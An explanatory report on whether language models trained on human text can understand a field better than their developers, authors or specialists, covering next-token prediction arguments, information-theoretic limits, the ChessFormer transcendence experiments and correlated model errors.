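# Can AI models trained on human text come to understand a field better than the people who made them?

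## Whose understanding a model might exceed

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. To make one, a company runs a learning program over an enormous collection of human writing and recorded activity, including textbooks, court rulings, forum arguments, chess games and laboratory protocols. The engineers who do this are experts in machine learning but in few of the other subjects the collection covers. Can the model come to understand one of those subjects better than the engineers do, or even better than the people who wrote the text?

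Hardly anyone doubts that a model can outdo its engineers in a subject they never studied. Whether it can outdo the people who wrote its training text is much harder to settle, and people often support this second claim with evidence for the first. Three terms help keep the claims separate. *Developers* are the people and company that build and train a model. *Authors* are the people whose writing or recorded actions make up its training data. *Specialists* are people with professional training and practice in the field.

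### How developers make a model

Training begins with next-token prediction. A token is a word or part of a word. The model is given the start of a text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It then receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 1/100 gives about 4.6. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, compares the task to autocomplete, which is fair as long as one keeps the scale in mind. A child has encountered 30 to 110 million words by the age of ten, according to Nolfi (2023) in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, while GPT-3, which OpenAI released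 in 2020, was trained on more than 200 billion.

This stage produces a set of probabilities, and somebody has to decide how the program turns them into an answer by setting its temperature. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each token at random, in proportion to the probability the model gave it. As the temperature falls towards zero, the program becomes more likely to pick the token the model rates most probable.

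A model trained only to predict the next token may respond to an instruction by continuing to write the instruction. Developers therefore train it further, first on good answers that people have written, and then usually by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, these are scored, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from human raters who say which of two answers they prefer or, in mathematics and programming, can come from an automatic check that the answer is right. Reinforcement learning is important to the argument below because it gives the model no example to copy.

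None of this guarantees that the developers know what their model has learned. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show in its answers what it has learned, can lag well behind training. According to Bowman, GPT-3 had been public for several months before researchers found that it did better on hard problems when they asked it to write out its reasoning.

### Four bars

"Better than people" could mean better than any of four things, which get harder to beat as the list goes down:

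1. what the developers know;
2. what any single author knows;
3. what the best specialists know;
4. what the whole human record contains, meaning everything that people have worked out and written down.

Suppose a beginning knitter asks a chatbot how to turn the heel of a sock and gets instructions that work. Few machine-learning engineers could have written them, so the model has probably cleared the first bar. It is still far from clearing the fourth, because the same instructions have appeared in knitting manuals for generations.

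The second bar is much easier to clear across many subjects than within one. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, give the example of a chatbot that can converse equally well about cryptography, international law and the work of Dostoevsky. Hardly any author could do that. But a model could manage it while knowing less law than a competent lawyer, so breadth of this sort tells us little about any one field. For a fair comparison, the model and its sources have to face the same questions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, study exactly this case, and their word for it is the one in their title. If *R* is the average score on some test, *h* is the model, and *f*₁ to *f*ₖ are the *k* people or programs that produced its training data, then the model achieves transcendence when

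*R*(*h*) > max { *R*(*f*₁), …, *R*(*f*ₖ) }.

In words, it has to beat the best of its sources. Beating their average is not enough.

Specialists know more than they have published. Some of what they haven't published is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people seldom write down, and a model trained on text has little chance of learning it. This is one reason to treat the third bar separately from the second.

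A result should clear the fourth bar only if specialists in the field would see it as an advance in what the field understands. Otherwise a pocket calculator would clear it by multiplying two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before, since the product is new to the human record. The record also contains raw observations that nobody has made sense of. A model that explained them would clear the fourth bar, because the explanation would be new to the record.

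### Four things called understanding

The word "understanding" also covers several abilities. With the tides in a harbour, one person can recall facts, such as yesterday's times of high water. Another can predict when high water will come next Tuesday. A pilot can perform a task, bringing a ship in over the sandbank. Someone who knows that the gravity of the Moon and the Sun raises the tides has a causal account that carries over to new situations, and can work out what would happen if the Moon were twice as far away, which no tide table covers. People can have some of these abilities without the others. Harbours had usable tide tables for centuries before Newton explained the tides.

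In people, though, the four tend to occur together, and examinations rely on this. A medical student who can recite the signs of a disease has usually also learned to recognise it in a patient, so an examiner can test recall and infer the rest. This inference is much weaker for a model. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes these systems' abilities as having a different "shape" from human ones, in that a model may answer one question correctly and fail another that a person would find equally easy. It therefore warns against carelessly using human tests to estimate what a model can do.

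Another problem with recall is contamination, the presence of test answers, or of text that gives them away, in the training data. A high score may then show only that the model was trained on the answers. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes how experimenters deliberately contaminated a model's training text by inserting German test sentences and their English translations in exactly the form the test would use.

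Good performance does not reveal what produced it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that even if a model does as well as people on a grammatical task, and researchers work out what it computes, they cannot conclude that people compute the same thing. Similarly, a model that correctly predicts an experiment or a planet's position may be using the specialist's theory, or it may be using another method that gives the same answers but fails when conditions change. Only a test under changed conditions can distinguish the two.

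Researchers have long disputed whether these systems understand anything at all. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI does not "think" or "reason" as people do, and how researchers could measure machine cognition better. The four kinds of understanding avoid most of that dispute because an experimenter can test for each of them. For each of the cases that follow, from chess to open problems in mathematics, this report therefore states which bar the model cleared and which kind of understanding it showed. The sock instructions, for example, clear the first bar by recall.

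### The simple case against, and the simple case for

The argument against a model exceeding human understanding is that training rewards it for writing what a person would have written, so at best it would do as well as people. Zhang and colleagues start from this expectation, then present evidence that it can be wrong.

Nolfi gives a more careful version of this argument. He reasons that people made human language and their mental abilities shaped it, so those abilities should be enough to comprehend it. A system that learns by predicting human text therefore does not need to develop any others. He expects no "alien abilities", his term for abilities unknown to humankind. He does accept that a model could outperform every individual, because it can combine the knowledge of many people and process long texts without losing track of them. So his argument allows a model to pass the second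 bar but gives a reason to doubt that it could pass a higher one.

I think the argument for ruling out the fourth bar is weaker than it first looks, and there are two reasons for caution.

Nolfi's limit applies to kinds of ability, not to the conclusions they can produce. A system that used the human abilities of reading, comparing and calculating on far more material than anyone can read might reach conclusions that nobody has written down. His argument also concerns models that learn only by predicting text. He contrasts them with AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and found strategies that no human player had known. Developers have since made reinforcement learning, which AlphaZero used, a large part of training, so current models are closer to AlphaZero.

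The first argument that a model can exceed the people it learned from is that there are many of them, not the single master pictured in the case against. Abreu and colleagues point out that a language model learns to mimic a whole group of people, and groups can do better than their members. To test this, they took a real network of facts, gave its entities fictional names, and created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts correctly and had random errors in place of the rest. They then trained GPT-2, a small older model, on millions of short paragraphs "written" by these experts. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

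The model's advantage over the experts depends on temperature. The experts' errors scatter over many wrong answers while their correct answers coincide, so the correct answer is often the most common one even when most experts are wrong. Near temperature zero, the model gives the most common answer nearly every time. At temperature 1, it reproduces the experts' mix of right and wrong answers, so its accuracy stays close to theirs. In this experiment the model clears the second bar by recall but falls far short of the fourth, because anyone who counted the experts' answers would have found the same facts.

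Real people also share misconceptions, and a majority vote preserves those. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge this and show that a model can still do better than every source if people write more about what they know than about what they get wrong. That assumption seems reasonable for contract law but poor for nutrition.

The other half of the argument in favor is about records of things that nobody understood. The online essay *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of Mars for years without finding the law behind them. A model that had to predict his next entry would do better if it worked out how planets move, even if Brahe never did. The essay claims only that training on human records could in principle lead a model to understand more than the people who wrote them, and it concedes that present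 models look "not quite there yet".

*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) reports that even fairly small models beat people at guessing the next token, which contradicts the claim that an imitator can at best equal people. The result is narrow, because developers train models on this very task and it is hardly a field that anyone sets out to understand. It is therefore little evidence about virology or physics.

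### Why the question belongs to the study of catastrophic risk

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI worry, for example, that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers are supposed to find such abilities before release and stop dangerous answers afterwards. Both are harder when the model knows more about the relevant field than the developers do.

A model's abilities are hard to find. Developers can forecast a model's average success at next-token prediction quite accurately from smaller models, but Bowman explains that they cannot forecast which particular skills will appear, and compares investing in a new model to "buying a mystery box". Nolfi concludes that larger models could acquire dangerous abilities without warning. Finding abilities is even harder for developers who don't know the field, because they have to think of an ability before they can test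 for it. An engineer who has never worked in a laboratory may not know which steps of a procedure beginners usually get wrong, and so may never ask whether the model can help with them.

Recognising a dangerous answer requires the same knowledge. An engineer may not be able to tell correct advice on growing a virus from a plausible mistake. If that engineer rates answers for reinforcement learning, they may reward whichever sounds more confident.

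VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that leading figures in AI admit they cannot fully control their systems because they do not fully understand them. Understanding how a model works would not give its developers knowledge of the subjects it is asked about. A developer who could trace every calculation inside a model would still need a virologist to say whether its advice about a virus would work.

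A model composes its answer on demand, and the first person to read it may be the user who asked. This weakens a reply a sceptic could make, that librarians have not read most of the chemistry books on their shelves and nobody considers that a serious problem. Someone who knew the subject wrote each of those books, and usually another person who knew it checked the text before publication.

At the first bar, laboratories can bring in outside specialists, and they do. This helps less as a model approaches the third bar, because fewer people are able to check its work, and past that bar there may be no one to hire. A model's lack of a causal account of its subject is little reassurance, because someone who wants to misuse its advice needs only for the advice to work, and accurate prediction or competent performance may be enough for that.

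## The argument that predicting human text can require more than human knowledge

The Brahe example belongs to an older argument about how much next-token prediction requires of a model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, gave an influential version in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), which uses "GPT", OpenAI's name for its language models, to mean language models in general. He was answering the view that a model trained on human writing must level off at human intelligence. He and Nate Soares returned to the subject in 2025, in the online answers that accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The story of Brahe and Mars comes from one of those answers, *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*

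Neither piece sets the argument out formally, but it needs four premises:

1. Human text records processes that its authors did not understand.
2. The training objective rewards a model for predicting those processes.
3. Training actually produces a model that predicts them.
4. People can get the model to show what it has learned.

The serious disagreement is over what training produces and what anyone can get out of the model afterwards. Few critics dispute the claims about text and the training objective.

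### Text that its authors could not have predicted

Predicting a text can take more ability than writing it did. Yudkowsky's smallest example is a list that probably exists somewhere on the internet. Each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves, so a line might read 8,633, 89, 97. Whoever wrote that line chose the primes first and multiplied them, which takes a few seconds. A model reading from left to right gets the product first and has to factor it to predict the rest of the line. When the primes have hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer.

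The list is an odd example of an author not understanding something, though, since the author knew the answer and just wrote it last. Yudkowsky's other example, the results section of a scientific paper, fits the premise better, because researchers often could not have forecast the results they report. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a companion answer from If Anyone Builds It, gives a hospital example. A medical report describes a patient with confusion and tremors, and the text breaks off just before the blood ammonia level. The doctor only had to copy down the laboratory's result, but the model has to guess from the symptoms whether the next word is "elevated" or "normal".

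One objection is that text records what people chose to write down, which is not always what happened. If journals prefer experiments that worked, a model can get better at predicting their papers by learning that preference, without learning any chemistry. A record may also contain too little information to support any explanation. We know Brahe's observations contained enough because Kepler later used them to work out the elliptical orbits, but we can't check a record this way if nobody has explained it yet.

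### What the objective rewards

With base-2 logarithms, the training penalty is measured in bits, and a probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of one bit. Suppose each entry in Brahe's journal could record Mars in any of 100 positions, all equally likely to an uninformed reader. A model that gives each position a probability of 1/100 has a penalty of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, per entry. A model that can narrow the choice to three equally likely positions has a penalty of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, which is about 5 bits lower. The reduction is the same whether or not Brahe could have made the prediction himself, because the calculation doesn't depend on his ability.

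The objective therefore does not limit models to human level, and they passed that level on ordinary text years ago. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the next token of web pages and got 29% right, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Seven of them spent about five hours guessing and did no better than the rest. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that models may outperform people on this task because they store more general knowledge than a person does, and may still be poor at planning.

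Yudkowsky went further and called it a "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being an actual human. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied the next day in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. He accepted that predicting internet text does not cap a model at human intelligence, but he objected to the comparison. Human brains also work partly by predicting sensory input, and doing that perfectly would mean understanding everything understandable in the observable universe. His example was a friend who had analysed collisions at the Large Hadron Collider for the paper on the detection of the Higgs boson, which required the friend's brain to predict the combined output of a huge number of particle collisions. He argued that both tasks are unlimited if one asks for perfection, so it isn't useful to call either one "harder". Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token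 Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws the same parallel, describing people as predictors of sense data on the level where AI is a predictor of tokens.

In later discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, defenders read the disputed sentence as the weaker claim that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant something like this, and Kulveit had never denied it. One reviewer still found the wording misleading and preferred *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a short post that answers "no" without ranking the two tasks.

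### Whether a model can contain more than its data

There is a more technical objection from information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another. A result called the data processing inequality holds that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from. Let *W* be the motion of Mars, *X* Brahe's journal, and *Y* a model computed from the journal alone. Then

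*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*),

where *I* measures how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The model cannot carry more information about Mars than the journal does.

The data processing inequality is a theorem that limits what a model can learn from its training data. For example, a model trained only on the nightly positions of Mars could never discover that Mars has two moons. But the theorem doesn't limit the model to what the people who recorded the data understood. Brahe's journal contained information about the shape of Mars's orbit that Brahe never extracted, and the inequality allows a model to extract it.

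The theory still has an awkward consequence. If the orbit was in the journal all along, then Kepler's years of calculation added no information, which is a strange way to describe one of the great discoveries in astronomy. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the problem to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. They propose a measure for observers who don't. Take every program *P* that can run within a time limit *T*, and choose the one that minimises

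|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)].

Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average surprise left over when the program predicts the data *X*. The length of the program with the smallest total is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure this observer can find. The leftover surprise measures what still looks random to the observer.

An astronomer who recorded Mars every night for 20 years would make about 7,300 entries. For a reader with no theory, each entry contains 6.64 bits of surprise, for a total of some 48,500 bits. A program that reduced the surprise to 1.58 bits per entry would cut the total to about 11,600. The program is worth having if it is shorter than the 36,900 or so bits it saves, which is 4.6 kilobytes, and if no shorter program predicts as well.

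The amount of structure an observer finds now depends on computing time and on the order of the data. Classical information theory assigns a list of primes and their products the same total information in either order. But an observer with limited computing time can easily predict the product when the primes come first, while the primes look random when the product comes first. Finzi and colleagues also use a less mathematical example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story, a model must work it out from the clues, whereas the novelist may have picked the murderer first and planted the clues afterwards.

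Their experiments reproduce this on a small scale. In one, a simple program generated strings of 512 symbols, choosing each symbol from a set of eight using a table of probabilities based on the previous symbol. The researchers showed a model part of the table and then the string. The model had to estimate the missing probabilities from the symbols it had already seen, and its final accuracy matched what theory predicts for a model that does so. The generating program never estimated anything, so in this toy case the model learned a method that was absent from the process that produced its data.

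Another experiment used records of chess games. Some models trained on the moves followed by the final position, and others on the final position followed by the moves. The games were harder to predict with the position first, because the model had to infer how the players got there. Yet after further training, the models that had seen the position first were better at judging which side had the advantage, and equally good at chess puzzles.

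*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) groups this work with an earlier theory in which computation can likewise "create" usable information. Here, "create" means making information usable, and the data processing inequality still holds for an observer with unlimited time. Finzi and colleagues add that high epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure a model finds will help with a particular task. They also ran a version of the hidden-information experiment in which the missing bits were hard to recover, and the computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits.

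### Whether training finds the law

Kulveit's main objection here is that knowing what the objective would reward tells us very little about what a system will learn. People would profit enormously from predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but nobody concludes that people can do it. Any real learner has limited resources and has to use them where they reduce its errors most. Predicting a person's random mistakes, for instance, would usually take more resources than the improvement justified.

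Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who also commented on Yudkowsky's post, offered the analogy of a rock paper scissors game in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted message and picks at random still wins a third of the time. If a trained system also wins a third of the time, the difficulty of perfect play is not evidence that the system is impressive. Yudkowsky grants that GPT "obviously" won't factor the products of large primes.

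The Mars example shows how weak the incentive can be. Suppose one token in a million is an entry like Brahe's. Learning to narrow 100 possible positions to three then saves 5 bits per entry, or an average of 0.000005 bits per token across the training text. A change that improved every token by 0.001 bits would save 200 times as many bits. One in a million is also a high estimate, because a training text of 200 billion tokens would then hold 200,000 entries, or more than 500 years of nightly observations.

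A model could also gain the 5 bits without any theory of planetary motion, by repeating the previous night's entry. Mars shifts by less than one degree a night against the stars, and each of the 100 positions covers 3.6 degrees, so the repeated entry will be right most of the time and one position out on nearly all other nights. A theory would improve the predictions only after a gap of several weeks, around the time when Mars appears to reverse direction, or if the entries were more precise. Brahe did measure more finely than this, so a law would have improved predictions of his data, but that improvement is a good deal smaller than the total gain from predicting Mars.

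Training could still find the law. Each entry changes the model's internal numbers a little, however rare the entries are. A method that works for Mars also works for Jupiter, and parts of it would help with almanacs and physics exercises, so the relevant text may be far more common than Brahe's journal. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize this kind of generality, and expect models to learn general reasoning skills from human text and then apply them faster and with fewer mistakes than people do. Whether training finds a particular regularity is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between regularities.

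Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, measured how well models learn material that makes up only part of their training text. They wrote short biographies of 320,000 invented people and mixed them with ordinary web pages. A model with 70 million adjustable numbers recalled almost none of the biographies when they made up between 10% and 25% of the text. Recall began to climb steadily only when their share passed 30%. More training barely helped, since at a 20% share the model still recalled almost none of the biographies after being trained on each one about 3,000 times.

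Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. The model has limited capacity, which training fills with whatever reduces the penalty most, so it doesn't learn the biographies until they are common enough to compete with web text. The threshold falls as models grow, and GPT-3 has 2,500 times as many adjustable numbers as the model above, so the 30% figure doesn't directly apply to it. Invented biographies are also a poor stand-in for planetary motion, because each one has to be memorised separately, while a single law covers every entry. But Gu and colleagues found the same sudden threshold when they repeated the test with a rule, the formula for the slope of a line through two points.

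Another difficulty is that models may be unable to learn in the cases the argument relies on. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* describes earlier work on problems that take several steps of reasoning. Models could not learn some of these problems from the answers alone, but could when the training text included the intermediate steps. Writers who did not understand a process cannot have written down those steps. Brahe's journal, for example, gives the positions of Mars but not the reasoning that would connect them.

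Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the language models of 2025 had not got this far. One footnote to *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* cites experiments in which models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Another notes that after they drafted the answer in early 2025, AI systems began to do new mathematical work, though their skills were not yet general enough to beat the best people at "the most visionary research". In a companion answer from *If Anyone Builds It*, they say nobody knows whether language models in particular will learn enough to automate science. The mathematics supports only their claim about what is possible in principle.

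They also point to AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a world champion in 2016. But AlphaGo learned partly from self-play, which AlphaZero also used, so its success isn't evidence about prediction alone. In the later discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the reviewer said that by 2024 the question of what pure text prediction could achieve was "academic", since language models now also get reinforcement learning.

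### What a model knows and what it writes

Even if training produces a model that understands medicine better than the doctors whose notes it learned from, its output is still a prediction of what those doctors would write, including their mistakes. Suppose a doctor misses a certain rare disease in eight cases out of ten and writes down a common one instead. For patients with the rare disease, a model that predicts this doctor's notes perfectly will give the wrong diagnosis a probability of 80%. At a temperature near zero, it will write the wrong diagnosis almost every time.

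The same patient's file may continue with laboratory results, which depend on the disease the patient really has, so identifying that disease helps the model predict them. A model could therefore have the information needed for the right diagnosis and still write the wrong one, because it predicts that the doctor would. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays you so well that she reproduces your mistakes, though she isn't necessarily as error-prone as you are. The comparison is fair, but a patient who asked a model imitating a doctor in this way for advice would still get the doctor's mistakes.

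A different prompt may help. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that a model trained on human chess games would only learn to play human chess. Another, Tom Shlomi, replied that if the records name the winner before they list the moves, a user can ask the model to continue a game labeled as a win for White. Similarly, a user could ask for the notes of an outstanding specialist, or begin a file with the statement that the patient recovered. The original commenter answered that the model would still be matching patterns in human games. The worry is greater at the fourth bar, because there are no notes by anyone who understood what no specialist understands. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem, but only where something can check the answers.

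Christiano asked a related question about where a model's useful thinking takes place. A model might think *in order to* predict what a human would say, or it might get its results *via* predicting what a human would say, by reproducing human reasoning one step at a time. To test this, he suggested asking the model to predict how a news story will turn out, and separately asking it to predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the same story. If the model forecasts better the second way, a significant part of its ability comes from copying human reasoning.

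Christiano thought each approach was better in some ways. Direct forecasting can use patterns in news stories that no person has noticed, while copying human steps seemed to him the most useful approach for most economically valuable work. In the limit, he expected models to be smarter than the people they predict and to gain almost nothing from copying them, but he also expected AI to transform the world well before then. The approach a model uses affects which bar it can reach. A specialist can follow copied reasoning because it shows its steps, but copying would keep the model from gaining any kind of ability that people lack, which is the limit Nolfi expects.

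In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between what a model knows and what it writes. They asked three small open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book or which company made a given product. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then paired every correct answer with every wrong one and defined the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. For example, two correct answers and five wrong ones make ten pairs, and a model that ranks eight of them correctly has a knowledge score of 0.8.

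They scored the answers in two ways. External scores used only the probabilities the model gives to tokens. For the internal score, they trained a simple classifier to judge from the model's intermediate calculations whether an answer was correct. The internal score indicated more knowledge than the external scores in all three models, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

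A model trained only to predict text can also fail to signal what it knows, because it learns the habits of expression in its training text. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes such a model, trained on Classical Chinese. In a test with 92 items, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones, so it distinguished the two internally. Its writing showed no matching doubt, and it used more expressions of uncertainty on questions whose answers it knew. The model had learned to use these expressions as classical texts do, as a rhetorical convention.

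These results support the idea that models hold more knowledge than they write, but the facts involved are ones that people already know. Gekhman and colleagues trained their classifier on about 2,000 questions with known answers. Someone looking for knowledge that no human has would have no such answers in that field, so they would have to use a classifier trained on known facts, which might not work on new ones.

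## Chess models trained only on weaker players' games

Chess offers a direct test of whether a model trained to copy people can outperform them. A rating sums up a player's results in one number, so an experimenter can train a model only on games by players below a chosen rating and then measure how well it plays. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024, and also proved when such a model can and can't outperform the people it learned from.

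### Why a perfect copy can't beat the best source

The proofs use the average score *R* from the definition of transcendence. Player *i* chooses move *y* in position *x* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y* | *x*), and that move earns a reward *r*(*x*, *y*), for example 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The player's score *R*(*f*ᵢ) is their average reward over the test positions. To achieve transcendence, the model *h* must outscore each of the *k* players who produced its training data.

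Next-token training pushes *h* towards the frequencies in the data. Suppose players choose a knight move in 70% of games and a pawn move in the other 30%. A model that gives the moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gives the knight move 0.99 has an average penalty of 1.39, because it pays so heavily whenever the pawn move turns up. With unlimited data, and if every player is equally likely to have produced any given example, the trained model is therefore the plain average of its sources:

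*h*(*y* | *x*) = [*f*₁(*y* | *x*) + … + *f*ₖ(*y* | *x*)] / *k*.

The model's score is then the average of the players' scores, which can't be higher than the best player's score. This is Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 1. If three players find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, the model finds it 40% of the time, less often than the best of them. A larger model or longer training wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the model has learned its sources perfectly.

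### What a low temperature changes

The proof covers a program that picks each move with the probability the model gives it, which is temperature 1. To apply another temperature τ, programs usually raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose every player picks the best move 40% of the time and each of six wrong moves 10% of the time. At temperature 1, the model also picks the best move 40% of the time. That rises to 73% at temperature 0.5 and 98% at 0.25. Near zero, the model always picks the most common move, which is the best one.

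Proposition 2 generalizes this. If always taking the most probable move scores higher than the best source, so does sampling at any temperature below some threshold. Otherwise, no such threshold exists. Two further propositions describe cases where the most probable move is the best one.

Proposition 3 needs only a single source, a perfect player who sometimes picks a legal move at random. Even if this player moves at random 90% of the time and has 30 legal moves, the best move gets a probability of 13% and every other move gets 3%. Proposition 4 concerns several players who each play perfectly in one kind of position and at random in the rest. With ten such players and 30 legal moves, the best move again gets 13% and every other move 3%, so the model plays every kind of position perfectly and beats every player on any test that includes at least two kinds.

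This fails when players share an error. Suppose they still find the best move 40% of the time but make the same tempting mistake 45% of the time. A model near temperature zero makes that mistake every time, whereas at temperature 1 it would be right 40% of the time.

The propositions also assume unlimited data. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how much data a learner needs to act as an error-prone teacher would without the errors, on a task with many steps. If the teacher errs at random on 20% of steps, only about one recording in 7,500 gets through 40 steps without an error, so the learner rarely sees the situations that good play leads to. They proved that the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. It grows much more slowly if the learner makes its own attempts and asks the same teacher what to do at each step.

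The theorem describes the worst case. Chess may well be better than that, because a position that arises after a blunder can still teach a model something about good moves. But the remedy isn't available for most of the written record, because an old textbook's author, for example, can't comment on a model's attempts.

### The ChessFormer experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained several models, called ChessFormers, with 50 million adjustable numbers each. The training data came from the roughly one billion games played on Lichess, a free chess website, from January to October 2023. ChessFormer 1000 was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, while the caps for ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500 were 1300 and 1500. The models received each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. They never received the rules, a picture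 of the board or the players' ratings.

To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 100 games against Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength, at each of levels 1, 3 and 5. They had first rated these levels on Lichess by running Stockfish there against Maia bots, which imitate human players. Level 1 was rated about 1550 and level 5 about 2140. A ChessFormer lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

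At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though Zhang and colleagues elsewhere put ChessFormer 1000 nearer 1450. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap. By the standard rating formula, a 500-point lead would give ChessFormer 1000 about 95% of the available points against the best players in its training data, and a 200-point lead would give ChessFormer 1300 about 76% against the best players in its own.

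The models' lead over the players they learned from is more certain than its size, because the players earned their ratings against people and the models earned theirs against an engine. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) notes that another chess model's rating differed by some 600 points between human and engine opponents. An earlier program, Maia 1, also showed a lead, and Zhang and colleagues call it their main inspiration. It was trained on games by players rated 1100 to 1200 but consistently plays at around 1500.

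Most of the improvement came from a few positions. The researchers took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at temperature 0.001 and, for every move, drew 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1. The low temperature raised the chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by 2.15 percentage points on average and by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the way weak players often play sensibly for many moves and then blunder. Because they tend to blunder at different moments, the most common move in any one position is usually safe.

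At the low temperature, the model became less erratic but not strong. Its moves matched Stockfish's first choice 30% of the time, up from 23% at temperature 1. A rating of 1500 is about average on Lichess. ChessFormer 1000 therefore clears the second bar by performing a task, but falls far short of the third.

Zhang and colleagues also found that several language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at a lower temperature. This supports the idea that a low temperature removes errors, but it doesn't test transcendence, because nobody gave the same questions to the people whose text the models had learned from.

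### Why ChessFormer 1500 stopped at its cap

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to stronger players' games being less diverse. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player with random errors added, so removing the errors gives a 1500 player. Removing random errors from a 1500 player wouldn't give a 2000 player, because 1500 players make fewer careless mistakes and are more often held back by knowledge they all lack.

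To check this, the researchers measured how widely players' choices vary in positions that come up often. If a share *p*(*y*) of players choose move *y*, and there are *n* legal moves, the measure is

−Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*) / log₂ *n*.

The measure of move diversity is 0 when everyone plays the same move and 1 when every legal move is equally common. Average diversity was highest for players rated below 1000, lower for those below 1300 and lowest for those below 1500, as the explanation predicts.

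I consider this weak support because the measure doesn't distinguish agreement on a mistake from agreement on the best move. In the example with seven legal moves, it is 0.90 when the errors scatter and 0.64 when 45% of choices fall on one mistake. But it drops to 0.44 when players find the best move 80% of the time, even though the most common move is then always right. The measure also leaves out most of the middle of the game, where few positions occur often enough to be included.

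Another possible explanation is that 1500 is about the limit for a model of this size learning from move text, which would explain why all three models ended up near that rating. Maia 1 is somewhat weak evidence against this, because it has a different design and reached about the same rating from similar players. A larger model with the same three caps would be a better test.

In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a model four times as large on about a billion Lichess games in which both players were rated at least 1800. The model always plays its most probable legal move, and it reached a rating of 1837 against a strength-limited version of Stockfish. Imitation can therefore produce play well above average when the data is better, but the result doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of data. Badanin warns that this rating is not on the Lichess scale, so it can't be compared with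 those of the players the model copied.

Shared errors are easier to see in votes among language models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models agree more in their mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues suspect stronger chess players do. Models may share errors partly because they have similar designs and training text, so these figures don't show how often human authors share errors.

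### Three ways to outdo every source

Abreu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Zhang's, describe three ways for a group to do better than its members. They call cancelling errors *skill denoising*, and the other two *skill selection* and *skill generalization*. They tested all three on their invented network of about 25,000 entities connected by about 54,500 facts.

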